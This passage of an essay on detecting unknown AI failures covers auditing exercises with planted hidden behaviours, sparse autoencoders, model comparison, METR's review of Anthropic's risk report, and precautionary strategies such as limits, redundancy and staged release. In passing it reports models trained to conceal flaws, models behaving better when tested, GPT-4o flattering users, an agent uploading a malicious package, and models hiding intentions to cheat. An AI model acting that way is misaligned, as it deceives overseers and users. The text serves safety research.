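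Grouping similar conversations avoids some of this difficulty, because nobody has to name the groups beforehand. Yu and colleagues describe work by Ghosh and colleagues, who found that prompts with the single label "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, such as practical planning and role play. Some prompts that seemed harmless drew harmful answers and were grouped with prompts known to be unsafe. A person can read a few examples from each group and decide whether anything is wrong, which takes far less time than reading every conversation.

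The result depends on how the program measures similarity. If it compares only the subjects of conversations, it will put honest and flattering answers about business plans in the same group. Lakkaraju's search for white dogs had the same limitation.

### Hunting for a planted flaw

It is hard to judge how good explorers are, because nobody knows how many natural failures they have missed. In an auditing exercise, researchers train a flaw into a model and see whether investigators who have not been told about it can find it. The researchers know what the flaw is, so they can count how often investigators miss it.

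*AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious. The models are also trained not to disclose these behaviours. An autonomous AI agent investigates them with whatever tools researchers allow, so the researchers can measure how much each tool helps.

Black-box tools send prompts to a model and examine its answers, while white-box tools examine its internal activity. In *AuditBench*, the agent investigating a model did best with black-box tools that used other models to write varied prompts. White-box tools sometimes helped too.

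Some tools worked well when researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent find more flaws. One possible reason is that an investigator has to decide when to use a tool and how to interpret the result. Suppose a tool lists fifty concepts that are active inside a model, including "praise". That result is useful to a researcher who is checking for that word, but an investigator who does not know what the flaw is may reasonably spend her time on the other 49.

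The difficulty also depended on how researchers had trained the flaw into the model. They can use invented documents that describe the model's behaviour, or demonstrations of the behaviour itself. The agent found flaws more easily in models trained on documents. A model that has read about its own behaviour may be more likely to mention it, although the result alone does not prove this explanation. Flaws were also harder to find in models that had been better trained not to confess them.

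An auditor therefore can't take one success rate from an exercise and apply it to every model. The rate matters because it determines how much comfort a developer can take from an audit that finds nothing. Let p be the probability of a serious flaw before the audit and d the probability that the audit would find it. If the audit never reports a flaw that isn't there, then

P(flaw | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

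Suppose the probability of a flaw, p, is 10%, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit would catch 80% of flaws, the probability falls to 2.2%. If it would catch only 30%, the probability falls to 7.2%. If it could not have found the flaw, the probability stays at 10%, no matter how long the audit took or how many conversations it covered.

### Splitting a model's activity into features

Interpretability researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts inside a model without choosing them beforehand. When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the layer's activity. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model may spread one concept over many numbers and use each number for many concepts. The sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe this activity as a combination of a few patterns, called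 features.

The researchers first run the model on a large collection of text and record the activity of one layer. They do not change the model itself. The autoencoder then converts each list of numbers, h, into a longer list, z, which gives the strength of every feature:

z = f(Wh + b).

The autoencoder learns W and b during training. In a common version, f replaces negative numbers with zero. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that z is much longer than h, so there is room for far more features than the layer has numbers. Next, the autoencoder tries to rebuild the original activity by multiplying the strength of each feature by that feature's pattern and adding the results:

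ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K,

where each d is a pattern, c is a constant list that the autoencoder also learns, and K is the number of features. Training then reduces

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_K|).

The first part measures the error in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises using many features at high strength, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers and its activity is (3, 4). An autoencoder could rebuild this from the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The single pattern (0.6, 0.8) with a strength of 5 gives the same activity for a penalty of 5λ. If the layer often produces activity in a 3:4 ratio, training favours a separate feature for it. Nobody has to specify what the pattern represents.

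Researchers interpret the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, or by changing its strength inside the model and seeing how the output changes. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), having only a few features active at a time makes each one more likely to correspond to a specific concept and leaves researchers with fewer to examine.

Some newer versions of this procedure replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. Transcoders, a related method, learn to approximate the output of one part of the model from that part's input, instead of rebuilding the activity at one point.

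### How far can anyone trust the labels?

A feature's label can be wrong. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) consider a label weak if it rests only on a few texts that activate the feature. If all of those texts are angry complaints, the feature might represent anger, complaints or exclamation marks. A better test is to use the label to predict whether new texts, such as calm complaints and cheerful sentences with exclamation marks, will activate the feature.

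Researchers have also applied the method to models with random parameters, which have learned nothing. In several settings, features from these models and from trained ones received similar scores on common measures of interpretability. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

It is even riskier to conclude that a concept is absent because its feature is inactive. An autoencoder may split one concept among several features, or a specialised feature may activate in place of a broader one. For example, a feature for dishonesty might stay inactive during a conversation about tax fraud because a separate tax fraud feature covers it. Someone who monitored only the dishonesty feature would then miss the problem.

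Changing a feature gives stronger evidence than reading its label, but it can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed a model's answer through a route the model did not normally use, so controlling the answer did not show how the model usually produced it. A developer investigating a safety problem might similarly suppress the wrong feature and believe she had fixed the cause.

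### Poor results on known concepts

In 2025 Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a layer's activity using weights learned from labelled examples, did this better than probes based on sparse autoencoder features. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

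Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly at controlling models. In one study, researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language by adding a pattern to its activity. One simple method finds this pattern by averaging the model's activity for texts in that language and subtracting the average for other texts. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, this method scored 84.5 with the original activity and 42.3 with autoencoder features. The two versions used different layers, so the features may not account for the whole gap.

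*Position* (2025) argues that such results should not discourage researchers from using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts. In the unsuccessful tasks, researchers already knew what they wanted to detect or control. To train a probe for harmful intent, for example, someone has to collect requests that show it. Nobody can collect examples of a problem that no one has thought of, but an autoencoder can be trained without labels.

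This is a good reply to the claim that the negative results make the method useless, but it doesn't show that the method finds important unknown problems. *AuditBench* comes closer to testing that, because its investigator does not know what flaw to look for. The agent still did best there by asking the models questions. Lamsiyah and colleagues think that a vocabulary of features can help with exploration, but warn that a useful feature may not be one the model relies on. In 2026 sparse autoencoders are a reasonable way to suggest possible problems that a developer can check by other means, but they are not reliable enough to rule a problem out.

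### Comparing two versions

A developer can narrow the search by looking only for what has changed between two versions of a model. She gives both versions the same texts and uses one autoencoder to measure the features in each. She then calculates how much each feature's average strength changed and starts with the largest changes. Most features should hardly change after a small update, so she may have only a few dozen to examine.

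Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used this comparison to find the activity associated with morally dubious characters in models with emergent misalignment. The training examples contained insecure code but no such characters, so finding this activity would have given a developer who expected only worse programming good reason to investigate. But Wang's team already knew that the models had become hostile. Their result shows that the comparison can help explain a known problem, and is weaker evidence that it would have exposed an unknown one.

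The choice of texts also matters. If OpenAI had compared GPT-4o before and after its April 2025 update using only programming questions, features connected with praise might have shown little change, even if they became much more active when people asked about their relationships. The earlier version also needs to be sound, because subtracting one version from the other hides any flaw they share.

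An autoencoder trained only on the old version has no feature for a concept that appeared during the update, so it may represent the new activity as a mixture of old features or fail to rebuild it. Researchers can train a shared set of features on both versions, which may then include features for new concepts. They can also look for texts on which the rebuilding error has increased, although this would show only where something had changed, not what it was.

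### Activity that remains unexplained

Sparse autoencoders never reproduce a large model's activity perfectly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained them on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activity (a measure of how much it differs from its average), leaving up to 35% unexplained.

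That percentage doesn't measure how much the missing part matters to the model. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by replacing a layer's real activity in GPT-4 with the version their largest autoencoder rebuilt from features. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation, so they evidently depended on the part the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

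Researchers who test a feature can keep this unexplained part in place. If they change the feature strengths from z to z′, they add only the resulting difference to the original activity:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where D contains all the feature patterns. Otherwise they would remove the unexplained part at the same time and could mistake the damage for an effect of the feature. This makes the test fairer, but the unexplained part remains unexplained.

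Rare concepts are particularly easy to miss. Suppose a pattern accounts for a tenth of a model's activity on one token in a million and occurs nowhere else. An autoencoder that omits it increases the average share of activity left unexplained by only one part in ten million. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the autoencoder to learn the pattern, even if it causes the model's worst behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe methods that give rare examples more weight, but a developer needs some idea of where the rare behaviour might occur to choose those examples.

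An autoencoder's settings can also greatly affect how many of the correct features it finds. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, researchers created artificial activity from 128 known features. An autoencoder that kept 20 features for each input recovered 98.4% of the 128, but one that kept 50 recovered only 23.4%. Nobody can calculate such a score for a real language model, because its correct features are unknown.

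### Recognising what nobody had imagined

Open-ended search can reveal unknown unknowns because people can often recognise that something is wrong without having imagined it beforehand. The Dutch sailors who came across the original black swans easily noticed that they were black. Similarly, a reader does not need a theory of emergent misalignment to find a hostile answer to a harmless question disturbing.

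The argument is much stronger for failures that look normal. If a model gives slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients, each answer may seem acceptable to the person who reads it. The difference appears only when someone thinks to compare the groups.

Sparse autoencoders only delay this problem. They produce features without anyone having to name them first, but somebody still has to decide which ones are worrying. Reading a million features at one minute each would take a person about eight working years. Researchers therefore use language models to label the features and then search the labels for words such as "deception". This search again relies on a list of problems they already know to look for, so they will probably overlook a feature whose label sounds harmless.

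The largest searches often depend on such lists. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's scan for further break-ins, which was practical because its first stage looked for signs of internet access. Using a model to check every record for anything odd would be more open-ended, but slower and more likely to raise false alarms. That model could also share the blind spots of the model it was checking, as Anthropic's monitors did.

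A more varied group of searchers can help. Yu and colleagues report that demographic groups sometimes disagree systematically about how harmful the same scenario is, and treat this disagreement as useful information. They recommend asking people affected by a system whether its tests reflect the harms they experience. A patient may recognise dangerous advice that a programmer would consider merely impolite. A varied group might notice a wider range of failures, but it doesn't help with a harm that has not yet reached anyone.

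Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones in an important respect. Researchers have to think of a flaw before they can train it into a model, so an auditing exercise can't include one that nobody has thought of. The investigators also know there is something to find, so they have a reason to continue after a hundred ordinary conversations, when someone auditing a commercial model may reasonably conclude that it is fine.

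But planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. *AuditBench* includes models trained not to confess, whereas GPT-4o flattered users openly and they noticed within days. Success rates on planted flaws may therefore overstate the chance of finding some natural flaws and understate it for others.

Researchers could get a more realistic measure from failures that people discovered by accident, since nobody designed them as puzzles. For example, they could give investigators a model trained on insecure code without saying what was wrong with it. Human investigators would have to be unfamiliar with the discovery, and an AI investigator should not have read about it during training. Each new discovery would soon become less useful as people wrote about it.

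### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

When Anthropic assessed its own models in the summer of 2026, it had to judge how likely undiscovered problems were. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" and considers separately whether a model might be misaligned only in particular contexts. The quoted claim resembles a probability for a catch-all category, since it covers serious misalignment that Anthropic's staff have not found and may not be able to describe.

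Anthropic supports the claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training deliberately designed to cause problems, the way it trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment, which tested the models themselves. Anthropic doesn't present any of these as conclusive, and it concludes from two of them only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". But several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they have different weaknesses.

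These arguments may share a weakness. If models can tell when they are being tested, they may behave better in tests than in real use. That would weaken the evidence from the alignment assessment, and perhaps also from Anthropic's experience with earlier models, so far as that experience comes from similar tests. The report lists this possibility among its limitations, along with context-dependent misalignment that is more harmful or harder to find than Anthropic expects.

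METR (2026) had already raised a similar concern in March, in a review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But METR knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that similar behaviour might remain undetected. It added that it was more confident the risk was low because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

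Those weeks are mainly evidence that disasters were uncommon in the ways people were then using the model. They are weaker evidence about rare situations, or about whether the model would behave differently if it had more power.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the later report. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

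The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is more serious than a disagreement about a number because, when d is low or unknown in the audit formula, finding nothing should change a developer's estimate very little. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

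Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say the publication process did not change their conclusions. They did not search for hidden problems themselves, so their review is better evidence about the strength of Anthropic's argument than about the models.

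No other company has an established method that Anthropic could adopt. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on those tests.

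Developers can avoid this problem for a while by relying on a model's limited abilities. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that way, even if nobody has found its flaws. But this argument gets weaker as models improve, and an unchanged search method won't get better at detecting flaws. If a developer can no longer rely on a model's limitations, she will need better evidence that her search would have found a serious flaw, or safeguards that work even if the search missed one.

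## What should be done when the worst failure cannot be named?

A search that finds nothing may leave the probability of a serious flaw almost unchanged, and the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. She might hold it back simply because she doesn't know enough about it, or she might release it with protections that limit the damage from failures she hasn't thought of.

Under the precautionary principle, people should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it is real. In the weak version, found in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the much stricter World Charter for Nature of 1982, activities should not proceed if people do not fully understand their potential harm.

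### Harm and ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a strict version of the principle but apply it only to harm that is both irreversible and system-wide. They call such harm ruin, and it includes human extinction and the end of life on Earth. A factory fire is not ruin, because the rest of society can absorb the loss and learn from it. They argue that if an action has a suspected risk of ruin, its proponents must show with near certainty that it is safe. For all other risks, they accept the usual weighing of costs and benefits.

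They treat ruin differently because small risks of it add up. If each trial has a probability p of ruin, the chance of ruin within n trials is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent trial carries a 0.1% risk of ruin, the total risk is about 10% after 100 trials, 63% after 1,000 and over 99% after 5,000. Someone who considers each trial separately may accept the 0.1% every time, because the next trial is never riskier than the last. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

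That conclusion holds only if the risk per trial does not fall quickly. If it halved after every trial, starting from 0.1%, the total risk would stay below 0.2% however many trials there were. The conclusion might therefore not apply to an AI developer who releases a new model every few months, if her safety methods improved fast enough. She could not tell from her record whether they had, because even with a constant risk of 0.1% she would have about a 90% chance of surviving the first 100 releases.

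Taleb and his colleagues also argue that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite, and so is the expected harm from any chance of it, however small. This is less convincing, because if every option has some tiny chance of ruin, every option has infinite expected harm and the calculation can't rank them. They avoid this problem by treating the risk from ordinary natural variation as practically zero, because the Earth has survived it for three billion years. But this record is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason that the safety case for the Brookhaven collider was flawed.

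The most useful part of their proposal is a test that doesn't require anyone to name the failure. They think analysts can tell whether harm could spread through a whole system by studying how its parts are connected. By this test, a few nuclear power stations are a matter for ordinary risk management, since an accident would be serious but local. Genetically modified crops fail the test because they can breed with wild plants and because nearly everyone eats them.

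Biologists at the University of Georgia's Parrott Lab dispute the second verdict. They argue that the feared chain of events, in which one crop displaces the others worldwide and a disease then destroys it, ignores biological constraints. Whoever is right, the dispute shows that the test still depends on knowledge of the subject, because an analyst who misunderstands how plants spread will also misjudge whether the harm can spread.

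### Can caution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he objects that the strong ones lead in "no direction at all". Every option has risks, including doing nothing, so anyone who applied a strong version consistently would have to reject them all.

Sunstein (2002) argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that regulators face risks whether or not they take precautions. Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs but keep useful ones from people who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Even spending on safety may cause deaths by making people poorer, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. On one disputed estimate, which Sunstein does not endorse, every $7 million of regulatory costs leads to one death. A limit on arsenic in drinking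 water that cost $200 million a year could then cause nearly 30 deaths a year, although in the best case it would prevent more than 100.

People also fail to foresee benefits. When physicists built the first laser in 1960, nobody could have listed all its later uses, from eye surgery to scanning groceries. A catch-all for unforeseen outcomes should include good ones as well as bad ones.

Taleb and colleagues have a good reply to most of these examples. Crossing a road can kill the pedestrian but not everyone else, so the strict principle doesn't apply to it. For the same reason, it doesn't apply to most new drugs or to arsenic in water. Unforeseen benefits can't make up for ruin, because ruin ends all later benefits.

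The argument for refusing any risk of ruin is weaker when inaction might lead to ruin too. If a new technology had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity but would remove a 0.3% chance that a pandemic does so, a person who cared only about avoiding ruin would use it. Taleb and his colleagues reject a similar argument for using genetically modified crops to prevent famine, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. That comparison works because people can recover from poverty, so it doesn't apply when the alternative carries a greater risk of ruin.

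*Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019) draws on the work of the physicist David Deutsch to argue instead that, since our knowledge may always be wrong, the only defence is to get better at inventing and criticising ideas so that we solve problems faster. That is right for errors that people can discover and correct in time, and holding back a technology can deprive them of the knowledge they would need. But it does not help against an error whose first visible effect is irreversible.

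Sunstein himself has come to accept a stricter rule, maximin, when the dangers are catastrophic and nobody can give them probabilities. Maximin means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome, and he considers it a poor guide to most policy. *Algorithmic Black Swans*, a law review article by Kolt (2024), draws on Sunstein's work on the rule. Kolt prefers maximin to the precautionary principle because regulators can apply it to inaction as well as action.

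However, maximin suits known unknowns better than unknown unknowns, because a regulator has to describe the worst cases to compare them. If she can say only that either policy might lead to something terrible and unforeseen, she can't use maximin to choose between them.

### Which premises fit AI?

Most AI failures could not cause ruin. If a hospital's model misreads scans, patients may die, but other hospitals can learn from the mistake. Sunstein's objection is strong here, because delay also does harm. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) mentions that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Where that is true, banning the cars leads to more deaths.

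People do not always direct their caution at the risks that spread. The law professor Hilary Allen observes that safety concerns dominate the debate about driverless cars but are much less prominent in discussions of algorithms in finance. By Taleb's test this is nearly the wrong way round. A crash normally affects one stretch of road, while losses in 2008 spread from bank to bank around the world. (A faulty update that reached every car at once would be another matter.)

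AI resembles Taleb's modified crops in how fast a mistake can multiply. Traditionally bred varieties spread slowly, and a bad one can die out locally, while an engineered variety can cover a large share of the fields within a few years. A company can release a new chatbot version to all its users within days, and any flaw will be in every copy. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package during a hacking exercise, 15 outside systems installed it.

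A failure can affect many people and still be reversible. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT when an update made GPT-4o flatter them, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The ruin argument applies only to systems that could do catastrophic damage and that nobody could recall or stop. METR's reviewers thought that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, so the argument will apply to more systems as abilities grow. It is a good reason not to build or release a system whose failure nobody could contain, but it is not a good reason to stop using AI in general.

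### Limits, margins and backups

A developer who goes ahead can still protect people against failures she can't describe, most simply by limiting how much damage the system can do. Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy office supplies with a payment card that has a limit of $500 a day. The agent might misread a price, fall for a fraud or keep repeating an order, but the company would lose at most $500 a day. The bank can enforce the limit without knowing why the agent is overspending. Capping an insurance payout in Taleb's fourth quadrant works the same way.

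The limit has to be outside the agent's control, and it covers only one kind of harm. An agent with a $500 limit could still send customers' addresses to a stranger. Developers also have to check that the limit is in place. Anthropic's hacking exercises relied on isolation from the internet, and a misconfiguration had removed it. Still, testing whether a connection is open is much easier than predicting everything a model might do with one.

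Dividing a large exposure into smaller ones can also reduce harm. Taleb and colleagues point out that a ten-metre fall injures a person far more than ten times as badly as a one-metre fall. If damage grows with the square of a failure's size, one failure of size 10 does 100 units of damage, while ten failures of size 1 do only 10. They recommend barriers that stop a shock from spreading from one part of a system to another. For a company with many AI agents, this could mean giving each agent its own passwords and data.

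A safety margin protects against any cause of failure that acts on the quantity it covers, even one nobody foresaw. A bridge that can carry three times its expected load may survive an overweight lorry, poor steel or an engineer's mistake. Planners for the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons. Planning for twice that would have covered the actual yield of 15, although nobody had foreseen the lithium reaction that increased it. Doubling would not have been enough at Fukushima, where the plant could withstand a wave of 5.7 metres and the tsunami was about 14 metres high.

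Safety margins are harder to apply to a neural network because there is often no quantity like load to measure. A developer can add safeguards well before a model reaches a level of ability she considers dangerous, which allows for some error in her tests. But no such scale would have measured how close a model was to emergent misalignment, so she could not have kept a safe distance from it.

Redundancy means having a second component ready in case the first one fails. It works against unnamed failures as long as the two don't fail together. Suppose several AI models check a medical recommendation, and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones. The table compares what happens if their errors are independent with what happens if 5% of the dangerous recommendations mislead every model. (The figures are invented.)

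| Number of models | All miss the danger, if errors are independent | All miss it, if 5% of cases mislead every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

If the models share the same errors, the third and fourth are almost useless. Their agreement may do harm, since a doctor who sees four models approve a recommendation will probably trust it more.

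Similar models share errors. The three that Kaddour and colleagues tested usually agreed when they predicted whether a programming task would succeed, and were usually wrong when they agreed. Szegedy's altered pictures, designed to fool one network, often fooled others too. This is to be expected, because developers train many models on much the same text with similar methods, and sometimes train one model on another's answers. Taleb and his colleagues illustrate the danger with the nineteenth-century potato famine, which shows that farmers who all grow one variety can lose everything to one disease.

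A simple investment rule is to divide money equally among several funds so that no single mistake is ruinous. The rule works best when the funds rise and fall independently. When they don't, an investor should reduce the total amount at risk. Similarly, a hospital that can't find AI models that fail independently could let AI decide less, or use a different kind of check, such as a pharmacist or a fixed maximum dose. The check also has to be working, and in Tempe the human backup in Uber's self-driving car was watching a video before the crash.

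### Releasing slowly and turning back

A staged release gives a system to a few people first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an unknown failure harms one user in 10,000. If a company releases the system to 100 million people at once, the failure will harm about 10,000 of them. If it starts with 100,000, the failure will harm about ten, and almost certainly at least one. Starting with 1,000 would be safer for users but less informative, because there is a 90% chance that none of them would encounter the failure.

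The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Releasing it first in a few hospitals, while doctors continued to make their own diagnoses, could have exposed these failures without anyone having to guess the cause.

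Staged release works only for failures that show up early and that somebody recognises. For example, the small group that tried GPT-4o's flattering update seemed to like it. Some failures also appear only when many people use a system, such as the traffic jam that a navigation app causes once enough drivers follow its advice.

If a failure does get through, the developer may be able to restore the previous version. The total harm then depends on how long the developer takes to notice the problem and to fix it. OpenAI took longer to notice GPT-4o's flattery than to restore the old version. If a subtler problem had taken six months to notice, it could have done harm for all that time, even if reversing it took only a day.

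Reversal also gets harder with time. Kolt quotes David Collingridge's account of what is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but can't foresee its consequences. By the time they know them, society has come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A developer who lets anyone download a model's parameters loses the option of reversal at once, because nobody can recall the copies.

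Dependence may already be a problem for essential services. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is quickly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If a power company replaces its control room staff with an AI system, it can't switch the system off safely unless somebody still knows how to run the grid. Keeping trained staff and old equipment costs money every year and seems wasteful until the company needs them.

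### Learning from small failures

Incident reports can turn one organisation's unknown unknown into a known danger for everyone else. They help most with Aven's second type of black swan, an event known to some people but not to those assessing the risk. Kolt noted in 2024 that there was a database of incidents involving AI systems in use, but no equivalent for incidents during research and development. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests in 2026 were research and development incidents.

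Reports are more useful when people use the same terms. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) points out that medicine took over a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that let researchers count the side effects of drugs. A doctor in any country can now report liver damage in terms that others understand, whereas OpenAI's testers could say only that GPT-4o felt slightly off.

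Taleb coined the word "antifragile" for things that gain from shocks. In *Position* (2025), Ming Jin and Hyunin Lee apply the idea to AI safety. A robust system keeps working under stress, a resilient one recovers afterwards, and an antifragile one improves. They want developers to keep exposing systems to rare and difficult situations after release, in simulations or on a small scale, so that they can learn from failures without serious harm.

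Jin and Lee also give a mathematical definition of a black swan. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value V is the total reward it can expect to earn. Let π* be the policy that is really best and π† the one that looks best to a system with mistaken beliefs about the world. The paper calls the difference between their real values the robustness gap:

Δ = V(π*) − V(π†).

A black swan occurs when this gap is large. Suppose a delivery robot can take a bridge or a longer road, and its model predicts a value of 10 for the bridge and 8 for the road. The bridge actually has a 1% chance of collapsing, with a value of −1,000, but the model assigns this zero probability. The bridge's real value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, and the road's is 8. The gap is the difference between these real values, 8.1. The model's overestimate of the bridge is a different quantity, 10 − (−0.1) = 10.1.

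Jin and Lee show that the gap is at least as large as the error about the chosen policy, minus that policy's apparent advantage over the best policy and any error about the best policy. Here that is 10.1 − 2 − 0 = 8.1. A system can therefore be badly wrong about the option it chose without a large gap only if that option looked far better than the alternatives or if the system was also wrong about those.

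This definition of a black swan is too wide because a large gap can come from an ordinary, frequent mistake, such as a robot underestimating the traffic every day. It is also too narrow because the robot's model contains every state of the real world, with some of the probabilities and rewards distorted. The definition therefore covers a robot that wrongly rules out a collapse, like the roulette player who was sure that her wheel was European, but not a robot that has no concept of a collapse, like the player who had never heard of a double zero. Jin and Lee also call black swans inevitable in complex settings, but the theorem they rely on shows only that some set of mistaken beliefs would lead to disaster, not that every system has such beliefs.

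The practical advice does not depend on the theorem. Jin and Lee note that people often find new ways around a chatbot's safeguards within days of each update, so a single test before release can't be enough. They present their approach as an addition to ordinary safeguards and accept that serious experiments belong in simulations or small trials.

Small failures can teach developers about large ones only to the extent that they share the same causes. A bank that survives many small frauds may improve its defences against fraud but learn nothing about a collapse in house prices. Training away every visible small failure may also leave a system whose remaining failures are harder to see. OpenAI researchers found that models penalised for reasoning openly about cheating could learn to hide their intentions and continue to cheat. Developers would do better to keep some tests that never influence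 training.

Taleb's own account of precaution limits this approach to local failures. In a healthy system, "local failure serves as information for improvement," but global failure does not.

### Asking insurers about imaginary disasters

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to identify more possible catastrophes and quantify their risks. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. One team would write detailed scenarios, moving events from the third group to the second. A second team of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would then estimate how likely each scenario is and what it would cost. The two teams would repeat the process, and decision-makers would use the combined results.

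American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the government's terrorism insurance programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but an insurer can look up which of its customers have buildings in the area.

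To combine the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model in which the total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of disasters so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If disasters arrive at a constant rate, the expected loss per year is that rate times the average loss. Suppose a familiar kind of AI accident happens once in ten years and costs $1 billion, which makes $0.1 billion a year. An imagined disaster that would happen once in 200 years and cost $100 billion adds $0.5 billion. An analyst who used only past events would report a sixth of the combined figure.

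Taleb's narrative fallacy helps to explain a weakness in the method. Detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, since every added detail must also be true. The chance of a bomb at that exact corner of Atlanta is practically zero, so underwriters have to treat the story as an example of a class of attacks and estimate the probability of the class. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, which should help, because someone who has spent weeks on a scenario may come to believe in it. They also expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears, as some stories will look far-fetched once an underwriter has to estimate their probability.

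Writing scenarios can't produce a probability for events nobody has imagined, but it can still help people prepare for them. An insurer that sets aside money for a radioactive bomb can use it after a chemical explosion, and a city with a plan to evacuate a district can use it in many kinds of emergency. The estimated size of the loss is therefore more useful in preparing for surprises than the scenario used to estimate it.

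### Rules for risks that nobody has listed

Kolt proposes five principles for regulators. They should try to anticipate large-scale harm, use a variety of strategies that don't all fail together, choose methods that still work as AI spreads, keep testing new ones, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The second principle is a form of redundancy. If one agency supervises everything, no one else is there to catch what it misses, so Kolt suggests having several regulators and private auditors that compete with one another.

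Kolt also describes an experiment in which a regulator pays people who find flaws in high-risk systems, offers randomly chosen groups different rewards, and compares the results with those of ordinary incident reports. The regulator could then plant some flaws and see whether anybody found them, as researchers do in auditing exercises.

Two of the principles conflict. Kolt argues that human oversight of every important system would be too expensive and that regulators will need AI to supervise AI. But an AI auditor may share the blind spots of the system it audits, as Anthropic's monitors did, in which case the protections are no longer independent. Regulators could keep a few random human inspections to check what the automated ones miss.

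European law deals mainly with foreseeable risks. Fry (2025) explains in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the dangers of intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Fry objects that some AI technologies involve deep uncertainty, in which nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm, so sorting them by risk gives a false impression of knowledge.

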